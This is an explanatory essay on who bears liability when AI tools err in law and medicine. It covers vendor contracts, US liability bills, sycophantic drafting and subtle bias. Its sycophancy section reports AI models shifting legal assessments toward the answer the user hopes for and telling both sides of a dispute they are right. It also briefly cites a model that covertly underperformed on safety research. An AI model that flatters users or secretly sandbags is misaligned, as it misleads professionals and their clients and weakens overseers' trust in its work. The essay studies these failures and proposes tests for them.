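A contract for an AI tool usually disclaims any promise that the output is accurate, obliges the customer to check it, and caps the vendor's total liability, often at a year's fees. It may also require either side to indemnify the other against claims by third parties.

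Professionals may recover little from OpenAI under its standard terms for individual users. Those terms have required users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before relying on it. They have also capped OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous twelve months. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 under that cap, unless the law of their state or country overrides it.

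Business customers can negotiate their contracts, but a cap on the vendor's liability can still be small compared with the loss. Suppose a law firm pays £30,000 a year for a drafting tool whose vendor promises that every citation is real. A false citation costs a client £400,000, and the firm compensates the client. Even if the vendor clearly broke its promise, a cap of one year's fees means the firm can recover only £30,000 from the vendor, leaving the firm and its insurer to cover the other £370,000.

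These terms may affect patients who never agreed to them. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities, in which the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Although the licence could not waive the patient's rights, it could help the developer show that it had never taken responsibility for making those decisions. This argument would be weaker for a tool that doctors have no practical way to check.

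An indemnity can shift the cost of a product liability claim from the maker to the customer. Suppose a patient wins $1 million from the maker of a defective tool, but the clinic had agreed to indemnify the maker against any claim arising from the clinic's use of it. The maker pays the patient, then claims the money from the clinic. The clinic's insurer may refuse to cover it, because many policies exclude liabilities that the insured took on only by contract. A court might read the indemnity narrowly, especially if the maker had been careless, but the clinic would also have to pay the legal costs of arguing for that reading. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA's October brief targets vendors' indemnification clauses.

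Medical Protection's paper says that the EU Directive stops manufacturers from using contracts with clinicians or healthcare organisations to dilute their responsibility. This is true of a manufacturer's liability to the injured person, but the Directive does not generally stop two businesses from agreeing which of them will ultimately bear the cost. English law is similar. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a vendor cannot exclude its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, but a hospital can still agree to reimburse the vendor for compensation paid to a patient. Treating AI as a product in law would therefore help patients more reliably than it would help the professionals who sign these contracts.

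Many AI companies offer their business customers an indemnity, but it typically covers copyright claims over the output rather than losses from bad advice. A hospital with a large budget might negotiate broader cover. A sole practitioner who clicks "accept" will get the standard terms, and would do well to check whether they require the practitioner to indemnify the AI company.

### The RISE Act and the AI LEAD Act

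Two US Senate bills would change these positions in opposite directions. Neither appears to have become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in January 2027.

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from civil liability for errors when a learned professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their tool to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical information about the model and its instructions, give professionals clear documentation of its known limits and failures, and keep all of this up to date. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

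The best argument for the RISE Act is that professionals know the patient or client and can judge whether an answer fits, provided they know the tool's weaknesses. Developers now have a reason not to disclose those weaknesses, because a published list of failures helps anyone who wants to sue. The bill would reward developers for publishing that list. Like the learned intermediary doctrine, it treats an informed professional as the patient's main protection.

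But the bill would go further than that doctrine, which protects makers only against claims about warnings. If an unknown bug made the hospital records tool drop the page listing a patient's allergies, a developer who was merely careless could be immune. A doctor who had no reason to suspect that a page was missing would not be negligent. A patient who reacted to penicillin would then have no claim against either of them. Documentation helps a professional only with errors that the developer knows about and the professional can detect.

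Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product and unreasonably dangerous defects. A business that deploys a system could be liable if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the system. The bill would also restrict contract terms that waive users' rights or limit a developer's liability.

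Its main attraction is that claimants would no longer have to establish that software is a product, a question courts have answered differently in different states. The patient with the allergy could base the claim directly on the missing page. The developer would also have a reason to look for such bugs before one harmed a patient.

Opponents can reply that legal costs might keep useful tools off the market. A small company whose software catches tumours that radiologists miss could face a federal claim over each tumour it misses too, and might have to spend heavily on experts even when it wins. Courts could reduce this risk by dismissing weak claims early and comparing the tool's error rate with that of a realistic alternative, but the bill's new status for AI would not set an acceptable error rate.

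## Sycophantic drafting: when the tool agrees with what the user wants

Courts, insurers and legislators have mostly dealt with AI errors that somebody can point to, such as an invented case or a missing page. Version C of the release memo has no such error. Everything it cites is real, but it sycophantically overstates the client's chances because that is what the client hoped to hear.

### Telling sycophancy from other failures

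A tool can agree with its user without being sycophantic, because the user may be right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes SycoDrift, a set of test conversations in which each of the user's claims is labeled for validity, stakes and openness. Graders can use these labels to distinguish appropriate agreement from agreement with a claim that needed correcting.

Several other things can produce a memo that looks like version C:

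- legitimate advocacy: the lawyer asks for the strongest argument for reopening the settlement and gets a one-sided memo, as requested;
- omission: the memo leaves out an unfavourable decision because the tool's search missed it;
- undisclosed underperformance: the tool does worse work than it could and gives no sign of it, as OpenAI reported of its GPT-6 Astra model on some safety research in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026).

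An investigator can test for sycophancy by changing only what the user wants. Suppose a tool's draft omits a decision unfavourable to the lawyer's client. If the decision is still missing when the prompt says the lawyer acts for the other side, the search is probably at fault. If it appears, the tool is probably responding to the lawyer's preference.

Sycophancy may change only the tone of a draft. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), which examines AI-written statistical reports, therefore measures changes in factual claims separately from changes in tone. A legal memo could call the same argument "difficult" or "credible" without changing any statement of law. Clients pay lawyers largely for that kind of judgement, so a change of adjective can be enough to prompt a hopeless motion.

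### How training on human approval can produce it

Developers usually train a chatbot to predict text, then have raters compare pairs of answers and pick the better one in each. They train a second system, called a reward model or preference model, to predict those choices, and adjust the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly. If raters favour agreeable answers more than they should, the reward model scores those answers too highly, and training makes the chatbot too agreeable, even if nobody intends it.

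The best-known evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, whose work *PARROT* (2025) summarises. They analysed about 15,000 comparisons and estimated that matching the user's beliefs made an answer about 6% more likely to be chosen. The effect is small, but training can apply it across a huge number of answers.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models. The researchers took questions on which a reward model had preferred the correct answer, then added a line in which the user suggested a wrong one. The reward model switched to the wrong answer in between 11.7% and 86.9% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. When the researchers tried to remove this tendency, the rate fell from 54.5% to 30.2% in one combination of model and questions but rose from 75.6% to 88.7% in another. These were small reward models, not finished products, so the figures don't show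 how often a legal drafting tool would agree with a user's mistake. They do suggest that a maker can't assume a fix has worked without testing it.

A legal tool could acquire the same fault from its own customers. If the maker asks lawyers to rate each memo when they receive it, the ratings arrive months before any judge rules. Lawyers may give five stars to a memo that promises success and three to one that correctly predicts defeat. Customer satisfaction would not reveal the problem either. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

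### Measurements in law and medicine

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant measurements. Twenty-five legal experts turned 461 Chinese and American court cases into simulated consultations. For each case, they recorded what the client believed and what the court had found. An AI model playing the lawyer could question a simulated client for up to ten turns and then had to submit a memo, which other AI models graded against the court record.

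GPT-5.5 did best of the 26 models tested. It scored 0.934 out of 1 for making claims that the consultation supported, but only 0.562 for legal reasoning. A model could therefore report the conversation faithfully and still get the law wrong.

In a dispute over performance pay, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the relevant facts. The consultation supported every claim in its memo, so a supervisor who checked the memo against notes of the meeting would have found nothing wrong. But the model adopted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages without first establishing whether any contract or policy entitled the client to the bonus, or whether a line on the payslip amounted to a promise to pay. It scored zero on resolving the legal issues.

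Zhang and colleagues call this legal sycophancy, but they did not run the same case with a client who hoped for the opposite result, so their main scores cannot separate sycophancy from weak legal reasoning. A model might have adopted the client's theory because the client favored it, or because the model could not produce a better one. Newer models may also do better.

*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) tested a different kind of pressure by giving models misleading material that looked authoritative. As the amount of material increased, accuracy fell from 35.7% to 14.8% on a set of legal questions and from 65.2% to 50.5% on medical questions. Larger models were more easily misled than smaller ones. The paper describes this as sycophancy, though deferring to a false authority isn't the same as giving users what they want. The two can combine when a lawyer pastes in the one case that seems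 to help the client and asks whether it applies.

Research on personal advice comes closer to a controlled comparison. *Reporting Under Pressure* cites a 2025 study in which researchers presented models with both sides of moral conflicts. In roughly half of the conflicts, the models told both parties they were right. In a legal dispute, opposing lawyers using the same drafting tool might likewise each receive a memo predicting victory. At least one memo would be wrong, and both clients might turn down a sensible settlement.

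### Version C as user error

Suppose the lawyer typed, "My client bitterly regrets signing this release. Can we reopen the settlement?" The tool's memo cites four real cases in which courts set releases aside, notes in one sentence that courts usually enforce releases, and rates the client's prospects as "reasonable". Without the remark about regret, the tool would have rated them "poor". The lawyer reads all four cases, confirms every quotation and files a motion to reopen the settlement, but the court denies it.

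The lawyer has two defences. The obvious one is that every citation checked out, so the lawyer did what *Ayinde* and *Farris* require. The other is that the lawyer had no reason to suspect the answer, because a lawyer who wants to help the client shares the preference that skewed it. Automation bias makes suspicion even less likely, and the CORA experiment on physicians suggests that genuine citations may do the same.

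But a competent litigator knows that courts rarely undo settlements, so a memo that relied on four exceptions should have prompted the lawyer to look for the rule. The lawyer could also have asked the tool to write the other side's response, which takes a minute. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) reports that under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, lawyers must review AI output carefully before relying on it. Nothing in that duty limits the review to citations.

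User error is therefore a convincing description of version C when the law is settled, but much less so when the law is uncertain. If appeal courts have disagreed about a new statute, one careful lawyer might put a client's chances at 40% and another at 60%. If a sycophantic memo moves a lawyer's estimate from 40% to 60%, that estimate is still within the range of respectable opinion. Under *Bolam* the lawyer is probably not negligent, even though the tool's bias persuaded the client to sue.

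### Version C as a product defect

The lawyer asked for a prediction rather than the best argument, which weakens any defence by the maker that the tool only followed the request. A maker that sells one tool for both jobs can reasonably be expected to keep them apart, for instance by labelling a memo as advocacy or assessment.

The maker can also point out that agreement is sometimes right, because a user's belief can be good evidence. If an experienced lawyer reports that the other side lied during negotiations, the tool should raise its estimate of success. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* cites work that defines sycophancy as moving further towards a user's belief than the evidence justifies, so some movement can be justified. But clients with bad cases hope to win as much as clients with good ones, so the client's regret is not evidence of whether the release is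 binding.

The hardest argument to answer is that there is no fixed standard for how independent a draft should be. Competent lawyers describe the same prospects in different words, so a slanted draft is harder to identify than a missing page. A court can still compare the tool's answers with and without the hint about what the user wants, which doesn't require knowing the perfect answer. It would then have to decide how large a difference is too large. A shift from "poor" to "reasonable" across hundreds of files looks like a fault, while a shift of one percentage point does not.

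Proving a defect would probably not help the client, whose loss is purely financial, but it could help a patient. If a GP tells a diagnostic tool that a cough is "almost certainly reflux" and the tool wrongly agrees, the patient may be injured because their cancer goes untreated.

### What Nippon Life's complaint alleges

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026, is the closest thing to a lawsuit over sycophantic legal drafting, although the complaint never uses the word. Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT analysed the letter from Graciela Dela Torre's lawyer and concluded that he had invalidated her feelings, dismissed her perspective and deflected responsibility. It says the legal drafting that followed "encouraged and reinforced Dela Torre's desire to challenge the Agreement".

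In her motion to reopen, she argued that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she had seen some of the terms only later. After the judge rejected the motion, she added Nippon Life to a second lawsuit. Nippon Life's complaint against OpenAI lists 44 motions and similar filings in that case, plus 14 requests for the court to accept facts without proof. The company is seeking the roughly $300,000 it says it spent, $10 million in punitive damages and an order to stop OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

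The complaint also alleges that OpenAI programmed ChatGPT to keep users engaged so that the company could collect their data for training, and that ChatGPT helped Dela Torre break her settlement in order to keep her talking. This is a stronger claim than the one about human ratings, because a chatbot can become sycophantic when raters like agreement, even if nobody set out to prolong conversations. Nippon Life would need internal evidence to prove the motive, but a product liability claim over the design would not depend on proof of motive.

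OpenAI argues that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill", as quoted in RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. It also argues that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself with ChatGPT's help, that users agree not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice, and that she was responsible for her own arguments. Kalish reports that OpenAI also says ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge and intent needed to interfere with a contract. Nippon Life replies that the relevant intent is OpenAI's, shown by how it trained the model. No ruling on OpenAI's motion appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

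Causation may be a weak point in Nippon Life's case. By its own account, Dela Torre asked her lawyer to challenge the settlement on 3 January 2025, four days before she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT, so ChatGPT did not give her the idea. Nippon Life has a better argument that she could not have produced so many filings without help. But a tool that warned her she would lose, while still drafting everything she asked for, might have produced just as many.

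Only part of the case applies when the user is a professional. A lawyer has a licence, so the claim of unlicensed practice mostly no longer applies. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* notes, citing Law360, that OpenAI's policies allow legal and medical advice when a licensed professional is involved. OpenAI's argument about responsibility becomes stronger, because a lawyer has a professional duty to review the output. Pierga points out that Opinion 512 does not apply to people who represent themselves. The criticism of the design still applies, since a model that shifts its answers towards what a user hopes to hear may do the same for a lawyer.

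### The four stages and the preference-sensitivity test

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* uses the lawsuit to explain where sycophancy enters a legal conversation. It describes four stages:

1. The system explains the law, tailored to the relevant facts that the user supplied.
2. It applies the law to the user's own situation.
3. It changes its assessment because of the conclusion the user wants.
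4. It recommends action or produces a legal document.

When the user is a member of the public, the article places the boundary between legal information and legal advice at stage two. It argues that sycophancy, at stage three, then moves the conversation to stage four. Dela Torre's alleged conversation fits this sequence. A lawyer's drafting tool is supposed to perform stages one, two and four, so only stage three is a fault.

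The article acknowledges that the stages cannot prove a system is sycophantic, and proposes a test for preference sensitivity. The tester gives the system the same facts and the same neutral task twice, but only one version includes a hint at the answer the user hopes for. The tester compares the conclusion, confidence, authorities cited, treatment of unfavourable law and recommended action, then changes a fact that should matter, such as whether anyone signed the release, and checks that the answer changes too. This second check catches a system that ignores hints only because it gives everyone the same answer. The article also counts reflexive disagreement as a defect.

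A single pair of answers would prove little, because a model's output varies between runs. The article recommends repeated trials and whole conversations, since a system that passes on one question may still drift over twenty. *Reporting Under Pressure* warns that an AI model used to grade the memos may be sensitive to framing, so lawyers should grade at least a sample without knowing which memos came from hinted requests.

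### From 10 errors to 40

Suppose an expert runs the test on the client's release, and the correct answer is that the settlement can't be reopened. The tool gets this wrong in 10 of 100 memos without a hint, and in 40 of 100 when the request mentions the client's regret.

The client received one of the 40 wrong memos that followed a request with a hint. If hints only add errors, 10 of those memos would have been wrong without the hint, and the hint caused the other 30. The chance that the hint caused this client's error is therefore 30 in 40, or 75%. Civil courts generally ask whether something is more likely than not, so causation may be provable even though nobody can see inside the model. If hints also prevented a few errors, the chance would be above 75%, because fewer than 10 of the 40 would have been wrong anyway.

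The result depends on the ratio between the two error rates:

| Wrong without a hint | Wrong with a hint | Share of the hinted errors due to the hint |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in 100 | 40 in 100 | 75% |
| 10 in 100 | 25 in 100 | 60% |
| 10 in 100 | 20 in 100 | 50% |
| 30 in 100 | 40 in 100 | 25% |

The hint is the more likely explanation for an error only if it more than doubles the error rate. The Ninth Circuit used the same arithmetic in 1995 in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a case about whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects. Other courts are more reluctant to decide an individual case on statistics alone. As the last row shows, it is harder to attribute an error to sycophancy when the tool is often wrong without any hint, though the client might then argue that the tool is unreliable.

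The client must also connect the memo to the loss. Suppose a correct memo had a 60% chance of stopping the lawyer from filing the motion. Multiplying 75% by 60% gives 45%, so the client narrowly fails. With these error rates, the client would need to show that the chance was more than two in three. Evidence that the lawyer had dropped similar claims after discouraging memos would help show this.

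Finally, the expert needs the right model, the original request and enough runs. A rise from 10 errors in 100 runs to 40 in 100 is very unlikely to be chance, but a rise from 1 error in 10 runs to 4 in 10 could easily be chance.

### When the user supplied the hint

The lawyer helped cause those 30 errors by mentioning the client's regret, and the tool helped cause them by responding to it. The memos would have been right if either had not happened. The maker will reply that the lawyer caused the errors, which is true but does not establish who is at fault. The next question is whether it was careless of the lawyer to mention the regret.

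Revealing the client's preferred answer in a request is usually not user error. Lawyers act for one side, and a request that hides the client's aim may produce a useless memo. Some hints are also hard to remove, since the client's angry email may be among the uploaded documents, or the tool may have stored an earlier conversation about the case. A maker that sells to lawyers knows that most of their requests will reveal a preference, so it can hardly call this misuse.

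The user's wording can matter, though. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which models were substantially more sycophantic when the user made a statement instead of asking a question, and even more so when the statement was in the first person. "I think this release is unenforceable" is therefore riskier than "Is this release enforceable?" Few lawyers could be expected to know this now. If the maker explained it clearly in training and in the product, a lawyer who ignored the advice would have less excuse.

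Some users do much more than hint at the answer they want. Suppose the tool rates a client's prospects as poor, and the lawyer objects three times until it produces a memo that rates them as good. The tool is at fault for changing its answer without a new fact or argument. But the lawyer rejected three correct answers and kept the fourth, which is much closer to what the Pinsent Masons solicitor did in continuing after repeated warnings. A court would have good reason to give the lawyer most of the responsibility.

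A doctor's hint is harder to judge because it may contain real information. The GP who suspects reflux has examined the patient, so the tool should give that opinion some weight, but it should still mention cancer as a possible cause of a three-month cough. A fair test would compare the tool's answer with the one it gives when the GP offers no opinion, and with what other doctors would say after hearing the same opinion.

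### Careless speech

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) look outside negligence and product law. They argue that obvious hallucinations are less of a danger than confident answers with subtle inaccuracies, oversimplifications or bias, which can convince experts as well as everyone else. They call such answers careless speech.

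On their definition, careless speech is text that responds to a factual request, appears authoritative and has at least one of several faults, including false statements, sources that represent only one viewpoint, missing context, no sign of uncertainty, and references that do not support the text. Version C has no false statements, but it relies on four favourable cases, barely mentions the general rule and sounds too certain, so it would count as careless speech if a request for a legal assessment counts as factual.

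Wachter and colleagues are concerned mainly with gradual harm to society, in which errors spread into reference works, later models train on them, and common opinions crowd out minority ones. They compare this to the Scots-language Wikipedia, where a teenager who did not speak Scots wrote a large share of the articles and few people noticed. They set aside individual financial loss because they believe existing law deals with it. Version C is a counterexample, since the lawyer may have taken reasonable care and product liability excludes the loss.

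They found only limited duties to tell the truth in EU law, most of them confined to particular sectors, professions or public bodies. The most promising legal precedent they found was a German ruling that held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. They propose a new duty to minimise careless speech, which would apply to companies that provide general-purpose models and to commercial applications built from them. Providers would have to align models with reliable sources and make the sources behind their answers more varied and representative. Wachter told the University of Oxford (2024) that current incentives favour limiting developers' liability and maximising profit over making models more truthful.

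One objection to the proposal is that somebody has to decide what is true. Wachter and colleagues share this worry and, according to the Royal Society's *Transparency needed to tackle lying AI*, want transparency and public involvement so that private companies do not control the truth. That could work for history or medicine, where people can consult a body of public knowledge. It would help less with the release memo, because a prediction about a judge's decision has no agreed answer until the judge decides.

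The definition is also very broad, because almost any short answer omits some context. A lawyer who wants a two-line summary does not want every school of thought. A regulator could limit the duty to omissions that would change a reasonable reader's decision. Version C's single sentence on the general rule would breach that duty, but a missing footnote would not.

A public duty might not compensate anybody either, since fining the maker of the drafting tool would leave the client out of pocket unless the law also allowed individuals to sue. A fine could still prevent more harm than a lawsuit, because the maker would have to correct the model for every user. In the United States, a general duty of truthfulness would also invite a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects much false speech.

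### Testing before release and telling users the result

The preference-sensitivity test could be more useful before a product's release than after an injury. A maker could take 500 closed files that courts have ruled on and prepare each request with and without a hint of the answer the user wants. Running each version ten times would produce 10,000 memos. At 20p a memo this would cost £2,000, though paying lawyers to check the grading would cost more. The files should include strong cases as well as weak ones, because a tool tuned to call every case weak would do well on the weak ones.

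Stanford Law School suggests that a developer whose model fails should hold it back, adjust it and keep watching for the problem after release. It also proposes that when a system is about to recommend action or draft a document for filing, it should separate what the user claims from what the record shows, set out the counterarguments and adjust its confidence. If the user already has a lawyer or a final judgment against them, the system would stop and refer them to a lawyer. This referral rule makes sense for Dela Torre but not for a lawyer's tool, which is meant to keep working in those cases. The other steps would suit a lawyer well.

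Disclosing sycophancy test results would let customers compare products. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists questions for AI companies, including how they measure sycophancy before release, whether they will publish the results and which outsiders may test their systems. For a law firm, a useful answer would be a figure such as "wrong predictions rise from 10% to 40% when the request states the client's aim".

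The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, might provide some pressure. Under a policy statement it proposed in July 2026, steering a model towards goals the user did not ask for, without disclosing this, could be deceptive, according to a Stanford Law School article. The statement is aimed mainly at state AI laws and does not mention sycophancy. Its application to models trained for engagement is the article's inference, and the agency would still have to prove that a reasonable consumer was misled about something important.

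Publishing the figure would give the maker evidence of an adequate warning, but it would also prove that the maker knew about the fault. A lawyer who had read the figure would find it harder to justify relying on a single memo. Some makers may therefore prefer not to run the test, but they risk being accused of negligence if they avoid a cheap test for a well-known problem.

A better-designed tool could write a second memo from a version of the request with the client's wishes removed, then show the lawyer where the two memos differ. This would roughly double the cost of generating a memo, and it would not remove hints about those wishes from the documents. But in version C the lawyer would see "reasonable" next to "poor" before filing, and would have a specific disagreement to investigate. A lawyer who ignored it would be making an ordinary user error.

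## Subtle bias: small errors spread over many cases

A lawyer who knows about sycophancy can at least reread the request for hints of the answer they wanted. Rereading would reveal nothing in version D of the release memo, because the tilt against one group of claimants does not depend on the user's wishes and is visible only across many memos.

A tool with a subtle bias may make fewer mistakes overall than one that errs at random, but its mistakes affect the same people more often. A tool that misjudges claims at random is sometimes too harsh and sometimes too generous, so over time no group loses more than another. Open discrimination is easier to spot than subtle bias. If a hiring tool rejects everyone over forty, one look at its settings is enough to prove it.

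Researchers test for bias by changing only the person's group and checking whether the system's output changes. If the output would stay the same, the system is "counterfactually fair." Bias can also harm groups that discrimination statutes don't protect. For example, a tool might undervalue claims from people who write badly or live far from a hospital.

### Care records and emergency cases

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, ran this test on social care records from London. Rickman took 617 descriptions of older people's needs and used AI to make a gender-swapped copy of each. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

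Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any measure, but Google's Gemma did. Gemma used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, "unable" 373 times versus 276, and "complex" 167 times versus 105. In one case, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "subsequent health complications".

Few people would notice this bias from the files on their desk. Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender, so the 97 extra uses of "unable" amount to about one for every 38 pairs of summaries. Checking for false statements would not reveal much of the bias either. Rickman searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented uses across all four models, so the bias lay mainly in what the women's summaries left out.

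Rickman did not test whether social workers would have given the women less care, and both models date from 2024. The contrast between them still matters for product liability because Llama 3 was about the same size and age as Gemma, which suggests that a summarising tool without this fault was feasible. However, Rickman cites other research in which Llama 3 showed more gender bias when it summarised Wikipedia content.

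Researchers have found larger differences in clinical advice. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* describes a 2025 experiment in *Nature Medicine* that tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases and collected more than 1.7 million answers. Each case had 32 versions with the same symptoms but different social descriptions, according to the review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for others, and offered advanced scans more often to high-income patients. Prompting reduced the bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases.

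A doctor who sees one recommendation could miss even a sixfold difference, because a mental health assessment is a sensible suggestion for many emergency patients. A hospital also cannot assume that an upgrade will solve the problem. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. OpenAI has since released newer models, which would need their own tests.

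### When the tool shifts its user's views

Professionals are supposed to correct a tool's bias with their own judgement, but they may do this less well if the tool also changes what they think.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes a study in which 2,004 people looked at mock search results on publicly debated issues. Some pages included an AI summary that emphasised either health harms or benefits. People who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy views closer to its stance than those of people who saw none. Summaries at the top of the page moved attitudes more than those in the middle.

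Writing with an AI tool might have a similar effect. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which autocomplete changed both what people wrote and the attitudes they later reported, and it offers an explanation. Its participants wrote with an assistant designed to favor one opinion. They accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they saw, so they had fewer chances to consider alternatives. The study could not strictly prove cause and effect, and a tool without that slant might influence people less.

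The text can also affect its readers. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) therefore defines distortion by how readers perceive the writer, not by how much the wording has changed.

None of this research observed lawyers advising clients. But a lawyer who has read 300 of the drafting tool's assessments may have come to judge what a typical claim is worth partly from the tool, and so could repeat its bias even when taking a careful second look. If most of the profession uses the same tool, the expert witness who tells a court what responsible lawyers would have advised may have absorbed the same bias.

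### A tool that is safer on average

Suppose 10,000 patients have a serious disease, and doctors working alone miss it in 8% of both majority-group and minority-group patients. Hospitals then adopt a diagnostic tool whose maker trained it mostly on scans from the majority group.

| Group | Patients | Misses without the tool | Misses with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 9,000 | 720 (8%) | 540 (6%) |
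| Minority | 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 100 (10%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 800 (8%) | 640 (6.4%) |

A minority patient with a missed diagnosis will find it hard to blame the doctor. The doctor followed a tool that reduces misses overall, and the error may have been one that careful doctors often fail to catch. The doctor would not have noticed the bias from experience either, because a doctor who treats 50 minority patients with the disease should expect five misses instead of four, and may not hear about some of them for years.

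The maker can point out that the tool prevents 160 misses overall, which may be enough to pass a risk-utility test. The patient's best answer is that a better version was available. If hospitals had used the tool only for majority patients, there would have been 620 misses instead of 640. A maker that knew about the gap could have warned hospitals or trained the tool on more scans from minority patients. As with the £2 citation checker, the tool's usefulness would not excuse leaving out a cheap improvement. The patient might therefore show a defect in the design or warning, but would still have to prove that it caused the missed diagnosis.

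### Twenty misses in a hundred

Doctors working alone would have missed 80 of the minority patients. If the tool added misses in this group and prevented none, it caused 20 of the 100 misses, so the chance that it caused any particular patient's missed diagnosis is 20%. That is well below the "more likely than not" standard, so all 100 patients would lose on these figures, even though the tool harmed 20 of them. As with the sycophantic memos, statistics alone would meet that standard only if the errors more than doubled, here from 80 misses to over 160.

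An English court dealt with this arithmetic in XYZ v Schering Health Care (2002), which Berz (2026) discusses in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*. Women blamed contraceptive pills for cardiovascular injuries, and the court considered whether evidence of a doubled risk could establish causation. The claims failed. Berz adds that such an approach needs sound and complete data. The doctrine of material contribution would not help the patients in the example, because the tool contributed nothing to 80 of the misses.

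However, 20% is only the minimum. Suppose the tool also caught the disease in 40 minority patients whom doctors would have missed. For the totals in the table to stay the same, it must then have caused 60 of the 100 misses, so the chance that it caused any given patient's missed diagnosis rises to 60%.

Individual records could settle the matter for some patients. If a radiologist marked a shadow as suspicious, saw the tool's all-clear and then deleted the note, the patient has ordinary evidence of the tool's effect. If a hospital shows doctors the tool's answer before they look at the scan, it will have no such record.

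Larger biases are easier to prove. If a tool recommends an unnecessary procedure six times as often for one group as for another, the bias accounts for five in six of the first group's unnecessary recommendations.

### What Berz would require of doctors

Berz mainly argues that a tool's better average performance should not by itself oblige doctors to use it. They should have that duty only if regulators have approved the tool, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and doctors have enough information to judge its limits. Otherwise, Berz warns, "the few are sacrificed for the many". The article covers diagnostic systems and excludes generative AI, but the example above is exactly the kind of case it addresses.

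Minority patients could get some protection before anything goes wrong. Under Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board (2015), doctors must tell patients about material risks. Berz thinks these may include a tool's known weakness in patients from their group. A doctor could also justify setting aside an endorsed tool with evidence that it works poorly for their patients, though unease alone would not be enough.

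Berz thinks there may be nothing specific to disclose if nobody has tested the tool on the patient's group. That gives makers a reason not to test. But Berz also suggests that relying on a tool that hasn't been validated for that group could be negligent, which would give hospitals a reason to demand performance figures before buying.

The patient would still not win if the doctor had a duty to disclose the tool's 10% miss rate. Suppose the patient, once told, would have asked for a doctor working alone. If the tool only adds misses, a doctor working alone would have missed the disease in 80 of the same 100 patients, so the patient still has only a 20% chance of having lost anything.

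### Discrimination law and Mobley v. Workday

Discrimination law suits subtle bias better in one respect, because it lets claimants rely on differences between groups. The EU Product Liability Directive does not compensate people for discrimination in itself, but other laws do. American law recognises disparate impact, where a practice falls harder on a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended it. Britain's Equality Act 2010 has a similar rule on indirect discrimination. In Essop v Home Office (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that candidates who had failed a civil service test did not have to explain why older and ethnic minority candidates failed it more often. That would help a claimant who can measure a model's bias but cannot inspect how the model works.

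The leading American case against an AI vendor is Mobley v. Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening platform and was rejected for all of them, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers. Chang explains in *Algorithm as Agent* (2026) that federal employment law also covers an employer's "agent", and that Mobley argued Workday was one because employers had handed over part of their hiring to it.

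In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. She reasoned that Workday's software was allegedly "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. A spreadsheet that an employer used to filter out older workers would not make its vendor the employer's agent.

In May 2025 the judge allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a nationwide age discrimination claim, a step for which Mobley had to meet only a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 have joined. Workday had disclosed that it processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, so a bias that changed one outcome in 1,000 would affect over a million applications.

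The case is still far from a verdict. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports a further ruling that Workday must face the claims. By September 2026 the claimants were seeking a class action, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked the judge to break up the age group. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

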